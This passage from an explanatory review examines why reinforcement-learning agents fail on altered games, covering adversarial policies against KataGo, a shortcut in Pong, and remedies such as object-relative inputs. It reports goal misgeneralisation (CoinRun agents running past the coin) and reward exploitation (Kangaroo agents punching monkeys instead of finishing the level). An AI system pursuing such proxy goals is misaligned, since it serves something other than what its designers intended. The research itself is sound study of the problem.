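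Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found that a program can play Go far better than any person and still lose to an opponent that doesn't play well. They trained agents specifically to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, and won more than 97% of games against it at superhuman settings. The agents won by leading KataGo into positions where it made serious blunders. The method also worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help. Additional training against such opponents didn't remove the weakness.

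The board and the rules stayed the same, and only the opponent's behaviour changed, as in Pong with the lazy enemy. Strong play against ordinary opponents therefore doesn't guarantee sound play against strange ones, even in a program far stronger than the Atari agents. But Wang and colleagues searched for the opponents that would do the most damage, whereas HackAtari used the lazy enemy because it should make the game slightly easier. So the Go result shows how badly a program can fail in the worst case, but not how often it would fail after an ordinary change. To compare the program fairly with people, researchers would have to train an opponent over a very large number of games against one professional who wasn't allowed to learn from the losses.

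## Why do the agents fail?

A lower score on an altered game shows that an agent has failed, but not why. The agent may rely on a cue that no longer works, or it may still play skilfully but pursue the wrong goal. It may have no way to respond when its usual action stops working. Or what it learned may work only with the colours and positions of the training screens. These explanations overlap, and several can be true of the same agent. But they predict different mistakes, so experiments can often tell them apart.

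### The shortcut in Pong

The clearest example of a shortcut in an Atari game comes from Pong. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, discovered it with an agent whose decisions people can read. The agent, called a SCoBot, chooses an action in steps:

1. It receives a list of the objects on the screen, with their positions, sizes and colours.
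2. Fixed formulas calculate relations between the objects, such as the vertical distance between a paddle and the ball.
3. A small neural network, trained with PPO for 20 million frames, chooses an action from these numbers.
4. After training, an algorithm copies the network's behaviour into a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions. In the game Skiing, for instance, the tree steers right if the left flag is more than 15 pixels away.

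In Pong, the tree's moves depended mainly on the vertical distance between the two paddles and very little on the ball, which the researchers had expected it to use. They then found that the opponent's paddle follows the ball's height with a small delay, so the two heights have a correlation above 99%. An agent that stays level with the opponent therefore stays roughly level with the ball. The ball also flickers on screen, which may make the opponent's paddle the more reliable cue.

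The decision tree describes only the agent that receives a list of objects. To test ordinary agents that play from the image, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible while it went on playing. This change should barely affect an agent that tracks the ball, but the scores of both the image-based PPO agents and the SCoBots fell to about the level of random play. DQN agents showed similar drops.

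The researchers then removed the opponent from the SCoBot's list of objects. The resulting agent could play both ordinary Pong and the version with the invisible opponent, using steep shots that are hard for the opponent to reach. So the failure was not due to the invisible opponent making the game too hard.

The evidence is strong for the object-based agent because the decision tree, the failure and the repair all point to the same cue. It is weaker for image-based agents because hiding a paddle also creates a screen unlike any in training, which could disrupt even a network that tracks the ball. The lazy enemy in HackAtari partly avoids this problem because the opponent stays visible, but it still produces combinations of ball and paddle positions that are rare in the ordinary game.

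A sharper test would keep the opponent moving with the ball but display its paddle 20 pixels too high. An agent that follows the opponent should miss the ball by about 20 pixels, always in the same direction. An agent that tracks the ball should still hit it, and an agent that can't cope with unfamiliar screens should miss in no consistent direction. Scores alone can't distinguish these cases because they don't record where the agent's paddle went.

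### Why training can't choose between two matching cues

Suppose the opponent's paddle were always exactly level with the ball. Let b be the height of the ball and e the height of the opponent. One policy chooses its action from the ball's height by some rule f, and another applies the same rule to the opponent's height. Since e = b in every training state,

f(e) = f(b)

in every training state too. The two policies press the same buttons, pass through the same states and collect the same rewards, so their expected returns are equal. Training improves a policy by comparing rewards, and here the rewards give it no reason to prefer the ball. Playing a million more games doesn't help, because the two cues agree in all of them.

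In the real game the match is slightly imperfect because the opponent lags a little. Tracking the ball might therefore earn slightly more reward, but the flicker has the opposite effect. When the difference in reward is this small, the cue the agent comes to rely on depends largely on which one the network learns more easily. A person brings other knowledge to the game, including that the aim is to hit the ball, while the agent has only the screen and the reward to learn from.

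### Why importance maps missed it

Researchers had drawn importance maps for Pong agents before anyone noticed the problem. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways to make such maps. Gradient methods calculate how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the network's output. Perturbation methods alter part of the image and measure the effect. Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards from the output, dividing it among the neurons and finally the pixels that contributed to it.

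Saliency maps show which pixels influenced a decision, but not how the network used them. Delfosse and colleagues' maps for PPO and DQN highlighted the ball and both paddles, which made the agents look sensible. But an agent could produce the same map by using the ball's horizontal position to decide when to move and the opponent's vertical position to decide where.

Maps can also depend on an object's size, colour and edges, and different methods can give different maps for the same network. Researchers tend to examine a few frames and then suggest a strategy that would explain them. Beylier and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Atrey and colleagues, who found that researchers had tested only 7% of such interpretations by experiment.

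A decision tree is easier to interpret because it shows the comparison behind a move. But it depends on the objects and relations that people supply, and a tree copied from one agent can't show how a different network decides. A tree can suggest which feature of the game to change, but an experiment is needed to show whether that feature matters.

### Skilled play towards the wrong goal

An agent can also fail without losing any of its skill. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, the platform game in which the coin is always at the far right of the level. They trained PPO agents on the ordinary levels, then tested them on new levels with the coin placed at random. The agents still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

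This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that happened to match the intended one during training. In CoinRun, the agent earned the same reward in training whether its goal was to reach the coin or to go right, just as in Pong it earned the same reward whether it relied on the ball or the paddle.

Langosco and colleagues counted two kinds of failure separately. Agents that died or got stuck had lost their skill at the game, while those that reached the end of the level without the coin had kept the skill but gone to the wrong place. Agents skipped the coin in this way much less often if it had been placed randomly in just 2% of their training levels.

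Counting how often the agent gets the coin would blur this distinction, because the coin sometimes lies in its path. A follow-up paper named after the game, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small advantage could come simply from avoiding monsters and lava, and the trained agent ran straight past coins that were not in its way. Langosco and colleagues similarly calculated how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. Their agents missed the real coin slightly less often than they would have missed an invisible one, so they may not have ignored it completely.

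The team found the same pattern in other games from the Procgen suite:

| Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese always in the top right corner of a maze | Cheese anywhere in the maze | Went to the top right corner |
| A yellow line to reach | A red line and a yellow gem | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
| Twice as many chests as keys, with a reward for each chest opened | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

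Choosing the yellow gem may not be a mistake, because nothing in training showed whether colour or shape mattered, and a person might also choose the gem. Collecting the extra keys is more clearly a mistake, because they could not earn the agent anything. In training, keys were scarce and every key was worth having, so collecting keys was a good substitute for opening chests and gave the agent something to aim for more often.

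### What does it mean for an agent to have a goal?

The goals in these descriptions are the researchers' interpretations of behaviour. An agent that runs to the end of a CoinRun level could be trying to move right or to reach the wall there. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the agent pass through the wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going through it every time, which fits "move right" better than "go to the wall".

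PPO also trains a second output, the critic, which estimates future return. The critic helps to train the policy but doesn't choose actions. In the permeable-wall test, its estimate was highest just before the wall and fell after the agent passed through, although the agent kept going. The critic also gave much higher values to screens from the end of a level than to other screens, whether or not a coin was visible. So the policy and the critic had learned different substitutes for the intended goal, the coin.

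To distinguish a wrong goal from a lost skill more formally, the researchers compare two explanations of a sequence of moves τ. In one, the moves come from an agent that tries to maximise some reward R. In the other, they come from a "device", which follows a fixed rule d without aiming at anything. The probability of the moves under each explanation is

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d)

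where the sums run over all the possible rewards and rules, and η is the probability that the researcher gives each of them in advance. A policy shows goal misgeneralisation if its reward in the test is low and, on average, the agent explanation fits its moves better.

The researchers tried this on a small grid in which the goal had always been in the same square. When the goal moved, one policy reliably went to the old square, and the calculation gave a 99.99% probability that it was pursuing a goal. Another policy, which had memorised one path and moved at random anywhere else, got a probability of about 7%. The calculation works on a small grid, but larger games have too many possible rewards to compare. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that the definition doesn't specify what counts as a low reward.

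### How rare can the exceptions be?

An agent can keep a wrong goal even if that goal doesn't always coincide with the right one in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains this with a mouse that looks for cheese in a maze. The cheese is in the top left corner in most training mazes and somewhere else in a share α of them.

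Suppose the return in each maze lies between 0 and 1. A mouse that always takes the best route to the corner loses nothing when the cheese is there, and loses at most 1 when it isn't. Its average return is therefore at most α below the best possible:

J(best) − J(corner) ≤ α

Training never finds a perfect policy, so suppose it stops somewhere within ε of the best return. If α is no larger than ε, training can stop with the corner-seeking mouse. For example, if the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of training mazes, this mouse earns at most 0.01 less than a perfect one. But it may earn almost nothing if the cheese is elsewhere in every test maze.

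The proof shows only that training can end with the wrong goal, but in the experiments it did. Agents trained with PPO on a fixed mixture of mazes still went to the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% or more of them. A game with keys and chests had a similar threshold. In a third game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, separating the two in about 1% of training levels was enough for the agent to learn to seek the cheese. Below these thresholds, the agents still scored well on the substitute goal, so they had kept their skill.

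The thresholds differ because some substitutes are easier to learn than others, and because both the amount and the frequency of variety matter. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper that repeated the CoinRun test, found that agents could find the coin anywhere once training had spread it over the last 20% of the level. In the maze with cheese in the top right, Langosco and colleagues found that agents kept using the location until the cheese had appeared across quite a large area.

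The moved coin is still the standard illustration of the problem, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses it to explain how an AI system can learn the wrong lesson from correct feedback. The report distinguishes this from goal misspecification, in which the feedback rewards the wrong thing.

Kangaroo is an example of goal misspecification. According to the game's documentation, the mother kangaroo should climb to her joey, but she can earn more points by punching monkeys at the bottom. Delfosse and colleagues found that agents scored highly by punching monkeys and never completed the level. If a variation removes the monkeys, these agents lose their main source of points. Their scores drop partly because training on the original reward never taught them to climb, although the drop looks like a failure to adapt.

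Pong is harder to classify. Delfosse and colleagues call the agent's behaviour a misaligned goal, since it aims for the opponent's height instead of the ball. But one could equally say it has the right goal, to return the ball, and a bad method of locating it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralisation, which they treat as a shortcut in the reward an agent seems to pursue, from a shortcut in how it chooses actions. The displaced-paddle test would show whether the agent still matches the opponent's height accurately. It wouldn't settle whether to call that a goal, but the repair would probably be the same either way.

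### When the usual action stops working

An agent can do badly on new levels even if every cue is as reliable as it was in training. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a new zoo. It can look through the enclosure windows, which works 95% of the time, or read a hand-drawn map, which is always right.

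In the training zoos, the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so training favours using the map. In a new zoo, it may misread the handwriting. If it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it would do better to look through the windows. The map always gives the right answer, so it isn't a shortcut. The robot fails because it has learned to read too few maps and its policy doesn't allow for that.

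Ghosh and colleagues turned this idea into a guessing game. In each episode, the agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and has to choose the right label out of ten. If it guesses wrong, it loses a point and guesses again for the same picture, up to a limit of 20 guesses. They trained DQN on 10,000 pictures and tested it on new ones. When its first guess was wrong, it repeated that guess until it reached the limit.

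Suppose that, as far as anyone could tell from the training pictures, a new picture has a 60% chance of being a shirt and a 40% chance of being a coat. The number of guesses then depends on the strategy:

| Strategy | Guesses if it is a shirt | Guesses if it is a coat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess "shirt" | 1 | 20, all wrong | 8.6 |
| Guess at random each time, "shirt" 55% of the time | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
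| Guess "shirt", then "coat" | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |

The first average is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 20 = 8.6, and the last is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4. Both strategies begin with the same guess, so the agent that switches is no better at recognising clothes. It just uses the fact that its first guess was wrong.

The strategy in the middle row is best for an agent without memory. If the agent chooses label y with probability π(y), it needs 1/π(y) guesses on average when y is correct. The overall average is the sum of p(y)/π(y) over the labels, where p(y) is the probability that y is correct. This sum is smallest when π(y) is proportional to the square root of p(y). If two labels have a 60% and 40% chance of being correct, the best strategy chooses them about 55% and 45% of the time.

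An agent eventually learns the right answer to every training picture. Its best policy is then to give that answer at once, so training doesn't teach it to switch answers after a wrong guess. Ghosh and colleagues ruled out a lack of exploration as the cause by giving DQN a record of every possible guess for every training picture. They also tested an agent that copied DQN's first guess and then guessed at random, and another that worked through the labels from most to least likely. Both performed as well as DQN in training and better on new pictures.

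### A hidden choice of environment

Ghosh and colleagues describe the general problem as an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a task in which the agent can't observe everything that matters. "Epistemic" means that something is hidden because the agent's knowledge is limited. The clothing picture contains everything needed to label it, but the agent hasn't seen enough examples to do so reliably.

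After training on data D, many environments M are still possible, and they differ in situations the agent hasn't met. The theory treats a test episode as if one of these environments were drawn at random, with probability P(M | D), and the agent weren't told which. If J(π, M) is the return of policy π in environment M, the expected test return is the average of J(π, M) over these environments, weighted by P(M | D). The best policy for the test maximises this average, and it may not be the best policy for any single environment.

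For example, imagine two equally likely games with three buttons:

| Button | Reward in game 1 | Reward in game 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −2 | −0.5 |
| B | −2 | 1 | −0.5 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Button A is best in the first game and B in the second. An agent without memory that doesn't know which game it is playing should press C, even though C is best in neither game. An agent with memory can do better by pressing A once and then choosing based on the result.

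Being right in nearly all possible environments isn't always enough either. Suppose a button gives 1 point in 99% of possible environments but takes away 200 points in the other 1%. Pressing it at every step loses about 1 point per step on average, while pressing it at random half the time loses half as much.

However, random behaviour doesn't always help, because an agent that explores everywhere will also make mistakes in situations it already handles well. Ghosh and colleagues prove that adding the same amount of randomness in every state can give results almost as bad as acting completely at random. A good policy should be decisive where it has enough experience and try alternatives where it doesn't.

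Their results in Procgen fit the theory. When PPO trained on only 50 levels of the Maze game, its return on new levels fell during training until it was below that of the random policy it started from. An agent that keeps walking into the same dead end won't find the cheese, which a random policy sometimes reaches by chance. A method based on the theory did better than PPO on new levels in three of four Procgen games, but it also trained several policies together, which may explain some of its advantage.

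This explanation works better for new levels than for new rules. In the clothing game, the 60% and 40% come from similarities between the training pictures and the new ones. An agent trained on one version of Freeway has no comparable evidence about how likely the cars are to stop, so the designer would have to supply the probability that the theory requires.

### Colours and positions

An agent's skill may also depend on details of the picture it saw in training. The convolutional layers of a DQN can respond to a paddle at any height, but the next layer has a separate weight for each filter at each location. If the paddle was always at one height, training is unlikely to have produced useful weights for any other. This could explain why A3C did so badly in Breakout when Kansky and colleagues raised the paddle by a few pixels, although that agent may have played poorly even before the change.

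Beylier and colleagues studied how an agent's dependence on particular objects develops in Breakout. They trained ten agents with each of four algorithms: PPO, the related A2C, DQN and its variant QR-DQN. All the agents had the same network design. At intervals during training, they drew importance maps for the same 50 screens and added up the importance of the pixels in each object. They call each object's share the agent's attention to it, though the share measures only the object's influence on the network.

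In all four groups, attention moved from the bricks and the on-screen score to the ball and paddle before the agents' scores improved much. But by the end of training, the bricks received about 60% of the attention in DQN and QR-DQN and only about 20% in A2C and PPO. Despite this difference, QR-DQN ended with about the same score as A2C and PPO, around 400 points, while DQN reached about 200.

The researchers then changed the colour of the bricks. They measured the relative change in average score,

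Δr = (r-changed − r-original) / r-original,

which resembles the performance change but doesn't subtract the random-play score. For DQN and QR-DQN, Δr came close to −1 during training, which means that the agents lost almost all their points. For A2C and PPO it stayed near 0. When the researchers instead recoloured the score display and the wall above it, changing a similar number of pixels, none of the agents suffered.

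The last result suggests that not every unfamiliar picture disrupts a network. The agents failed only when the change affected something they depended on. The DQN agents that Farebrother and colleagues tested on Breakout also fit this pattern, since they lost points when the bricks became invisible.

Beylier and colleagues trace part of the difference to the replay memory that DQN and QR-DQN learn from. But the algorithms also differ in other ways, and with only four of them, the link between attention and robustness is a correlation. A good player looks for gaps in the wall, so paying attention to bricks isn't a mistake in itself. The agents may fail because the network relies on the original shade to recognise a brick.

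The Breakout test changed colours but left every object in its place, so it can't show whether the agents also depended on fixed positions. Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to testing this. A simulated human arm had to press whichever of four coloured buttons matched the colour on a display. The agent could see the scene and also received the arm's joint angles and forces. When the buttons never moved, the agent relied more on these signals than on vision, because it could learn where each button was and had little need to look for it.

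The researchers trained other agents with buttons that shifted by 10 cm at random, and these agents paid significantly more attention to the buttons. This supports the idea that fixed positions encourage an agent to stop using what it sees. But the agents with moving buttons also learned the task far less well, with an average score of −4.5 compared with 76.4, so incomplete learning could explain some of the difference in attention. The comparison also only measures attention after each kind of training. A direct test of whether agents rely on position would be to move the buttons after training with fixed ones and see whether the arm reaches for the old places.

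### Which explanations fit the other failures?

For Pong, CoinRun and recoloured Breakout, researchers changed one feature and saw the failure that a particular explanation predicts. Most of the failures on other altered games have no such diagnosis. Several explanations fit them, and further tests could decide between these:

| Failure | Explanations that fit | A test to separate them |
|---|---|---|
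| Freeway with stationary cars | The agent steps forward on a cue from moving traffic, or it keeps waiting for cars that will never pass | Record where the chicken stops, then start the cars again for a moment |
| Amidar with one segment already filled in | The agent has memorised a route, or any change to the screen disrupts it | Fill in a segment far from the player in the middle of a game |
| Space Invaders with moving shields | The agent uses the shields as landmarks, or its network responds badly to shields in new places | Move all the shields the same distance and see whether the agent's own position shifts with them |
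| Hero from level 5 | The agent has memorised the early mazes, or it lacks skills that the later ones require | Start it in new mazes that are as easy as level 1 |

In ordinary Freeway, waiting always works eventually because every car drives on. When the cars have stopped, a policy that waits for a car to pass can wait for the rest of the game. The DQN network receives only four frames as input, so it can't detect that it has already waited for a minute. If this conjecture is right, the agent is repeating an action that has stopped working, as in the guessing game. Moving the cars briefly would test this. If the chicken then crosses the next lane, the agent can still cross and is stuck because it lacks the signal of a passing car.

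Witty and colleagues' Amidar agent, which mostly stood still after a small change, could be stuck in the same way. A memorised route would explain why the change mattered but not why the agent often failed to fill in even one segment. A general sensitivity to unfamiliar screens is unlikely to be the cause if the agent carries on normally when a distant segment changes mid-game.

Researchers can also separate the explanations by testing whether the network still encodes the ball's position when the screen is altered. They train a simple formula to predict the position from the network's internal activity on ordinary screens, then try it on altered ones. If the formula still works, the network still encodes the ball's position, and the failure comes from how the policy uses that information. If it doesn't, the altered screen has probably disrupted the network's representation of the ball, and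 a remedy aimed at the agent's goal would not address the cause.

Blüml and colleagues go further and attribute the drops across their simplified Atari games to shortcuts in general. The decision tree and the hidden-opponent test support this explanation in Pong. In the other games, an agent would show the same drop if it had memorised positions or couldn't tell when waiting had become useless.

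## Which changes to training and inputs help?

Researchers have tried to make agents more adaptable by changing what they experience in training or the form of their input. Several of these changes raise scores on altered tasks, but higher scores don't always mean that the agent has learned more. If a programmer removes all colour from the input, the agent will pass any test with new colours because the programmer already knew that colour didn't matter. Tests on altered games are meant to show whether an agent has learned for itself what matters in the task, so the value of a remedy depends partly on how much of that knowledge people supply by hand.

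### Altered screens and simpler networks

Image augmentation alters the screens that an agent trains on. The training program shifts, crops or recolours copies of each screen and trains the network to respond to the copies as it does to the original. One way to do this is to add a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

L = L-RL + λ D(π(s), π(f(s)))

L-RL is the ordinary training loss, f(s) is the altered copy of screen s, and D measures how much the agent's action probabilities differ between the two screens. The weight λ sets how heavily this difference is penalized. An agent that moves up on the original screen and down on a shifted copy is penalized, so training makes its responses to the two screens more similar.

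Without such training, simply shifting the image can ruin an agent's play. In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) trained PPO agents on the ordinary images of Atari games, then tested them with the whole picture moved within its empty border. Everything stayed in view and the objects kept their relative positions, yet the agents lost 88% of their performance across ten games. In Pong, their average score fell from 17 to −19. Training on randomly shifted screens, a common form of augmentation, would probably reduce the loss, but the experiment did not test this.

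The designer has to know which alterations leave the right action unchanged. Turning Pong upside down, for example, swaps "up" and "down". Kansky and colleagues used a version of Breakout in which a brick's colour showed whether hitting it gained or lost a point. Random recolouring would be harmful there, because it would train the agent to ignore colour.

Augmentation also leaves many shortcuts intact. In Pong, shifting the picture vertically moves the opponent and the ball by the same amount. Their heights still match, so an agent that follows the opponent does just as well on the shifted screens. Hiding the opponent on some training screens would make this shortcut unreliable, but a designer would be unlikely to think of doing so without already suspecting the shortcut.

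Weltevrede and colleagues group augmentation with domain randomisation, which varies settings such as speed or friction during training. Both aim to make the training tasks varied enough to include the test tasks. Both work best when the designer can predict what will change.

Regularisation restricts the network instead of changing the screens, so it requires less knowledge of the game. A common method adds λ Σ w² to the training loss, where w is each of the network's weights. Large weights increase the loss, so training preserves them only if they improve performance enough. With this penalty and dropout, Farebrother and colleagues' agents scored better on altered Freeway but worse on Breakout with invisible bricks. A penalty on weights can discourage complicated responses, but it may not prevent an agent from following the opponent in Pong, since that is no more complicated than following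 the ball.

Blüml and colleagues describe domain randomisation and training against harmful disturbances as partial defences. In their view, neither prevents agents from failing when a cue they rely on disappears.

### More exploration

Training on one task gives an agent little incentive to learn about situations that a good player never reaches, but a changed task may immediately put it in one. Weltevrede and colleagues therefore tested whether agents adapt better if they explore more than their training task requires.

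Their argument starts with the states that an agent could reach in training by some sequence of actions. If it acts perfectly in all of them, it will also act perfectly in any test that starts in one of them, because its actions can't take it outside that set. An agent that has learned only the best routes has no such guarantee, because it may never have visited the square where the test begins.

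The researchers trained DQN agents for 500,000 steps in a four-room grid, where each agent could turn left, turn right or move forward. An agent chose a random action with probability ε and its preferred action otherwise. The researchers lowered ε steadily from 1 to 0.01, over the first 50,000 steps for some agents and over as many as 500,000 for others. That works out to about 6% random choices under the shortest schedule and about 50% under the longest.

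Unlike in the usual Atari set-up, the replay memory was large enough to hold every step, so the early exploration remained available throughout training.

Each agent trained on 40 starting situations and was then tested on 40 new ones. In one test, the rooms and the goal were familiar, but the agent started in a new place or facing a new direction. In the other, the arrangement of doorways was also new. Across 100 training runs, more exploration improved average returns in both tests but barely affected them in training.

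The benefit also depended on how the agent used its stored experience. When the researchers doubled the training time, test returns began to fall after exploration ended, as the memory filled with repetitions of the same good routes. They avoided the decline by sampling evenly from the different combinations of state and action instead of from all the stored steps, so that an action tried once in a given state counted as much as one repeated there a thousand times.

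To find out which part of the network had improved, the researchers next froze its early layers, replaced the later ones with a single new layer, and trained that layer only on the routes of agents that already played well. Despite this narrow training, networks whose early layers came from agents that had explored more still did better in new situations. The wider experience had therefore produced a more useful internal description of the rooms.

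This is encouraging because the designer doesn't need to predict the exact change. However, the experiment used a nine-by-nine grid, and Weltevrede and colleagues leave more complex tasks to future work. The agent also trained on many doorway arrangements from the same generator as the test. Its input always centred the map on the agent, which removes much of the difference between starting positions.

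In Atari games, more exploration should help most with unusual positions. Witty and colleagues' Amidar agent, which trained with 50 random actions at the start of each game, did better in all the altered conditions. But an agent's moves can't stop the cars in ordinary Freeway or make the opponent pause in ordinary Pong, so the agent can encounter those changes in training only if someone alters the game.

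### Working out the hidden setting

Ndir and colleagues built agents that estimate a hidden setting, such as gravity, by condensing their recent moves into a code. The main innovation is how an agent learns that code.

Earlier methods worked in two stages. First, an encoder network ψ turned a list of past moves L into a code l = ψ(L), and a second network D used the code to predict the next state. Training reduced the prediction error

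|D(s, a, l) − s′|²,

where s is the current state, a the action and s′ the state that followed. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a policy to use its code. Such a code may contain details that help with prediction but make no difference to the choice of action. For example, it might describe how a robot slides on its back, although a robot that walks well never falls over.

Ndir and colleagues train the encoder and the policy together. When the policy performs badly, the training signal passes back through the policy into the encoder and changes both. The encoder's output then retains whatever information helps the policy act.

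They tried this on four simulated control tasks and compared it with three alternatives. One agent received no information about the setting, another received its true value, and a third used a code from a separately trained prediction network. The table shows the total area under each agent's learning curve, averaged over ten runs, so higher numbers mean more reward over the course of training:

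| Task and setting that varied | No information | True value | Separate code | Joint code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole: time between steps | 287,170 | 283,847 | 285,018 | 285,528 |
| Swinging up a pendulum: its length | −115,649 | −80,745 | −108,771 | −78,892 |
| Driving up a hill: engine power | 1,722 | 1,104,599 | 103,512 | 510,677 |
| Walking on four legs: body mass | 57,552 | −20,673 | 53,651 | 62,282 |

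The joint code did better than the separate code on every task, though only slightly on the pole task. Giving the agent the true value worked by far the best for driving up the hill but worst for the walking robot. So giving an agent the true value doesn't automatically help, because the agent also has to learn how to use it.

These results come from the training settings and don't measure zero-shot adaptation. Ndir and colleagues report that their method also outperformed earlier ways of inferring the context when the settings were new to the agent.

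The method needs several settings in training, with the agent's moves grouped by setting. With only one setting, the code would have nothing to distinguish, so training on ordinary Pong alone would not lead an agent to learn to recognise a lazy opponent. An agent trained against several opponents with different habits might learn to recognise a new one within a few points, and a game of Pong is long enough for that to matter. But to set up this training, the designer would have to know that opponents can differ.

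### Masks and lists of objects

Other researchers change the input. An object-centric agent receives a description of the objects on the screen, which removes much of the irrelevant detail before learning begins. Blüml and colleagues tested several such agents on altered Atari games. All of them learned with PPO, so the researchers could compare them with a PPO agent that learned from ordinary images.

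One agent received binary masks, which show where the objects are without their colours. Its results differ sharply between changes of colour and changes to the game:

| Game and change | PPO with images | PPO with binary masks |
|---|---|---|
| Boxing: the player turns red | 99 → −1 | 96 → 96 |
| Breakout: the paddle and ball turn red | 391 → 4 | 259 → 256 |
| Freeway: all the cars turn black | 31 → 25 | 33 → 33 |
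| Boxing: the boxers switch positions | 99 → 57 | 96 → −65 |
| Freeway: the cars stop | 31 → 8 | 33 → 0 |

The agent with masks receives the same input before and after a recolouring, so its choices can't change. Its results on recoloured tasks show that the researchers removed the right information, but they don't show whether an agent can learn to ignore colour. When the boxers switched positions, this agent did far worse than the agent with images, and when the cars stopped, it made no crossings.

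SCoBots, the object-based agents whose decision trees revealed the Pong shortcut, lost about 20% of their human-normalised score across all the variations, the smallest loss of any agent in the comparison. They lost less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games that people played. But all the object-centric agents still did badly on many of the changes to how a game works.

The SCoBots also seem to have scored low on the original games, averaging about 21 points in Breakout, compared with 391 for PPO with images, and 51 in Boxing, compared with 99. An agent that loses 20% of a low score is still a weak player. Less skilled agents may also have fewer habits that depend on the exact details of the original game. To separate the effect of the input from that of skill, researchers would have to compare SCoBots with image-based agents that score about the same on the original games.

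Freeway is an exception, because the SCoBots' score there was close to PPO's. The SCoBots made about 30 crossings in ordinary traffic and appear to have made 41 when the cars stopped. An agent trained only on moving traffic can therefore do better when the road becomes easier. But SCoBots receive ready-made measurements, such as distances between objects, which give them some of what the image-based agent would have had to learn.

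### Positions relative to the player

A list of objects normally gives each position as screen coordinates, which can be hard to learn from. In Asterix, the player moves between horizontal tracks and collects objects such as cauldrons. Suppose the player is on track 1 at position 0 and a cauldron is on the same track at position 5. Later, the player is on track 3 at position 4 and a cauldron is on that track at position 9. The player should move right in both cases, but all four coordinates are different, so the agent may have to learn the same response twice.

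Derstroff and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the position of a chosen object, which they call the anchor:

Δp(i) = p(i) − p(anchor)

Δv(i) = v(i) − v(anchor)

Here p(i) is the position of object i and v(i) is its velocity, the change in its position since the previous step. In both Asterix situations, the agent receives the cauldron's relative position as (3, 9) − (3, 4) = (1, 5) − (1, 0) = (0, 5), which means on the same track and five to the right. This form of input is called ORCA, short for Object-Relative Coordinates fixed to Anchor.

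It also solves the problem of shifted pictures. If every object moves by the same amount k, then

(p(i) + k) − (p(anchor) + k) = p(i) − p(anchor),

and the input stays exactly the same. The agent can still compare any two objects, because subtracting their relative positions gives the distance between them. What it loses is the anchor's own position on the screen, though it can often infer this from objects that never move.

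The ORBiT agent feeds these inputs to a transformer, a network that relates each item in a list to the others. It converts each object into 128 numbers, passes these through three transformer layers and averages the results before choosing an action. The average doesn't depend on the order of the objects, and the network can accept any number of them.

The researchers trained five kinds of agent on 13 Atari games for 40 million frames and repeated the training with five random seeds. They then tested the frozen policies on shifted pictures and on one HackAtari variation for each of ten games. The original scores below are interquartile means of the human-normalised score:

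| Agent | Original score | Loss after shifting | Loss on HackAtari |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with images | 0.69 | 88% | 7% |
| Simple network, screen coordinates | 0.62 | 44% | 62% |
| Simple network, relative coordinates | 0.77 | 5% | 7% |
| Transformer, screen coordinates | 0.54 | 50% | 30% |
| ORBiT: transformer, relative coordinates | 1.10 | About 1% | 4% |

The losses use a slightly different scale from Blüml and colleagues' performance change because scores are measured relative to the lowest possible return in each game rather than the score of random play.

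Agents that receive lists of objects benefit greatly from relative coordinates. Changing only the coordinates doubled the transformer's score on the original games and reduced its HackAtari loss from 30% to 4%. The simple network gained less on the original games but even more on the variations. Shifting does not change the relative inputs, so the small deviations after it are due to chance.

ORBiT's results are much closer to those of PPO with ordinary images, which lost only 7% on the same ten variations. ORBiT had the higher aggregate score on the original games, but PPO with images had the higher average on eight of the 13 games and ORBiT on four. In Asterix, ORBiT averaged 213,542 points and PPO 2,800, but in Ms. Pac-Man ORBiT averaged 2,449 and PPO 3,907. ORBiT's aggregate of 1.10 therefore doesn't mean that it reached the human tester's level in every game.

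The transformer with screen coordinates was also an unusually weak starting point. It lost at Boxing, averaging −11, while every other agent in the comparison scored at least 90. Part of the rise from 0.54 to 1.10 comes from fixing failures that the image-based agent never had.

### Which variations did ORBiT pass?

The small overall loss depends heavily on the choice of variations. Only one of them, the easier ice floes in Frostbite, was among the 15 that people played in the HackAtari study. The average scores were:

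| Game and change | ORBiT | PPO with images |
|---|---|---|
| Alien: one egg left | 1,511 → 1,584 | 1,644 → 1,908 |
| Amidar: enemies become pigs | 195 → 189 | 578 → 591 |
| Boxing: boxers switch positions | 90 → 92 | 92 → 91 |
| Breakout: added gravity | 330 → 277 | 205 → 185 |
| Freeway: stopped cars, "tunnel" version | 32 → 32 | 32 → 32 |
| Frostbite: easier ice floes | 261 → 215 | 285 → 46 |
| Kangaroo: random player position | 3,526 → 3,406 | 6,188 → 6,006 |
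| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 2,449 → 214 | 3,907 → 466 |
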